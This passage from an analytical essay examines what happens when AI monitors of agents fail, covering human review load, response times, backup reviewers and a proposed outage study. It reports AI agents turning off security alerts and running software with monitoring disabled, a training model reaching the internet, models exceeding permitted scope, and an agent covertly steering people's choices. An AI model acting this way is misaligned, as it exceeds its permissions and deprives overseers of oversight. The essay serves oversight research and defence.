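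The filter between the monitor and the people is therefore also a reviewer whose failure would matter. If it stopped while the monitor kept running, people would face 2,000 times as many transcripts. At five minutes each, reviewing the usual 50 takes about four hours a week, while reviewing 100,000 would take roughly 280 people working 30 hours each. Even a much smaller surge could be a problem. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 5,000 extra flags would take years to clear at 50 a week. However, people may be able to review more than the 50 they review now, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency.

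Human response can also take longer than detection, even when the monitor works well. When a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. A monitor that took one minute instead of 15 would have shortened the incident by less than a tenth.

Whether people can undo the harm depends on what the agents were doing. Staff can stop a training run and return to an earlier copy of the model. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) could pass the problem on by influencing the next model's training or sabotaging its tests. They don't document a case of this. If it happened during an outage, restoring the monitor would not repair the new model.

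Outsiders may help if the harm reaches them, as Hugging Face did, but they can't always tell whose agent caused it, and the company responsible may not tell them straight away. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach the next day, but treated its agents' activity on an outside wiki as another case of a problem it had already documented in its research.

The agents may also cause the outage themselves. On 3 October, an OpenAI agent repairing a test system turned off automatic alerts to the security team. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, it had taken an earlier instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, to cover those alerts too. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents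 starting software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI has not established whether the agents followed instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid being monitored.

Both explanations weaken the comparison with Wikipedia. ClueBot NG's outages had nothing to do with which edits arrived, so the unreviewed edits were probably much like the reviewed ones. If agents switch off monitors mainly in tasks where they also overstep in other ways, harmful actions will be more common in the unmonitored work than in the rest. A company that assumed its usual rate of harm would then underestimate the damage.

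Grokipedia therefore predicts a delay of weeks or months for an undetected failure in a laboratory. People would review almost none of the volume in that time. The restored monitor could read the stored logs quickly, but the result would depend on whether the logs were complete and how much harm could still be reversed.

### Should a person or a second machine take over?

Bainbridge, like Mitchell and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt that people can take over well after long periods of supervising. But the older research mostly concerns someone who controls a single process and may have to react within minutes. Uwe Friedrichsen, who applies Bainbridge's ideas to language models in *AI and the ironies of automation*, warns readers to treat some of the comparisons to industrial plants with caution.

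An agent can usually stop while the person overseeing it catches up, but a plant can't always do so. Bainbridge's argument about lost knowledge therefore carries over to agents better than her argument about fast reactions. However, an agent's user wants to get on with their own work and so has a reason to approve, whereas a plant operator has no comparable wish to get past the alarms. Research on other systems may therefore be too optimistic about how much attention people will pay when overseeing agents.

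Boris Tane, a software engineer, proposes that AI agents respond first to alerts about faulty software, repair what they can, and call a person only for something new, "with the evidence already assembled". He has started a company based on this idea. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes a related argument from the volume of decisions, noting that one fraud-detection model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour.

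The catch rates support using a machine to judge individual actions. A backup reviewer that stopped only half as many dangerous commands as Anthropic's classifier would still have stopped about three times as many as the paid testers did. Volume alone is a weaker reason to use a machine, because one that judges every transaction may judge many of them wrongly.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, objects to Tane's proposal. He expects agents to fix many ordinary faults, but he worries that in a difficult incident they will try repairs that make things worse, and that people will then have to understand both the original fault and what the agents did to it. People might even have to fight agents that keep repeating a failed repair.

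Hochstein is making a forecast, and he doesn't cite an incident in which this happened to AI agents on call. People also repeat repairs that don't work, as the engineers at NATS did. His objection applies most strongly to agents with permission to change a live system. A backup reviewer that can only pass or block actions has less opportunity to make an incident worse.

Tane's proposal has a different weakness when the reviewer fails silently. An agent can call a person about something new only if it recognises the situation as new, and a reviewer with a blind spot may not detect anything unusual. That person also depends on evidence that the agent chose. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people picked the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. They don't give the rate for people without an agent, so the size of the effect is unclear,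 but the result is a good reason to show people the original logs as well as a summary.

A second reviewer must also be available when the first one stops. If two reviewers were each down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. A single shared outage of three hours, like the one in September, would add more than three times that. The cause of that outage is not fully known. SpaceX apologised to its "compute partners" for a failure at its data centre in Memphis, and Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX. Some observers suspected that users who lost access to Grok and Claude then overloaded OpenAI. If so, a company that planned to switch providers would have been competing for capacity with everyone else who was switching.

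A backup that works differently from the main reviewer avoids some of this. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested language models on payment approvals and found that models reading the same record tended to fail together. Adding a program with fixed rules made the group's failures more independent. Such a program can run without an AI provider, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* notes that fixed rules cover few new kinds of failure. The program could still approve routine actions while everything else waits.

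People are still needed to decide whether to stop the agents, find out why the reviewer failed and judge whether to trust it again. These tasks are few enough for people to handle, and none requires spotting one dangerous item among thousands. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* suggests asking whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI. At the rates above, Anthropic's agents would produce roughly 20 to 40 million transcripts in that time, too many for people to review. A more useful test for a laboratory is whether it can stop its agents and keep them stopped for 72 hours. Reid and colleagues recommend two controls that would help. They say that shutting down an agent should also shut down the helpers it started, and that agents should have a time limit so that any left running stop by themselves.

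### A study of what happens when an AI monitor stops

Most of these predictions rest on comparisons with other systems, because none of the sources cited here measures how errors and correction times changed while an AI monitor was down. Outside researchers have tested the monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

The nearest documented case is at Anthropic, where classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on traffic through the platforms where people rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company had not noticed the gap earlier. The length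 of the gap is useful evidence about detection, but it doesn't show how many harmful exchanges got through or how the same people would have behaved with the classifiers on.

A company could answer such questions from its own outages if its systems logged when each reviewer stopped giving verdicts, when someone noticed, and when the reviewer returned. They would also need to store every action that passed in the meantime, with enough context to judge it later. The reviewer's own log would not be enough, since it may stop when the reviewer does.

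After each outage, the restored reviewer, a different kind of reviewer and a sample of human experts would judge stored actions from the outage and from comparable hours before and after it, without knowing which period each action came from. Researchers could then compare how long harmful actions from each period went unnoticed in the normal course of work. They should count harmful actions that only the later review found as still undetected. Leaving those out would make detection look too fast, just as ignoring vandalism that nobody reverts does on Wikipedia.

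The study should also test whether agents behave differently without the check. OpenAI describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, run with classifiers for hacking switched off. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. There was no matching run with the classifiers on. Even with one, researchers would need to count attempts rather than completed actions, because a classifier that blocks actions lowers the number completed even if the agent tries just as often.

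How much outage data researchers need depends on how large a change they want to detect. In the workload used throughout, a full day of outage contains 10,000 actions, about ten of them harmful attempts. One such day would give researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of attempts, if they already knew the normal rate well and the attempts were independent. To have the same chance of detecting a 10% increase, they would need about 800 harmful attempts at the normal rate, or 80 days of outages. Only a large company, or several that pooled their records, would have enough data.

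Real outages also don't happen at random. An overloaded server may fail when agents are busiest, and an outage at a provider may stop the agents too. Researchers could avoid this problem by withholding the monitor's verdicts for randomly chosen tasks in a sandbox while the monitor kept running in the background. They could tell the agents in half of those tasks that nothing was monitoring them.

The same experiment could measure the human fallback. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws among agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. They also propose separately timing the steps from action to flag, from flag to human review, and from review to repair. American law already requires comparable tests of airport screeners and medical laboratories. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably overstate real performance, because people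 and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test.
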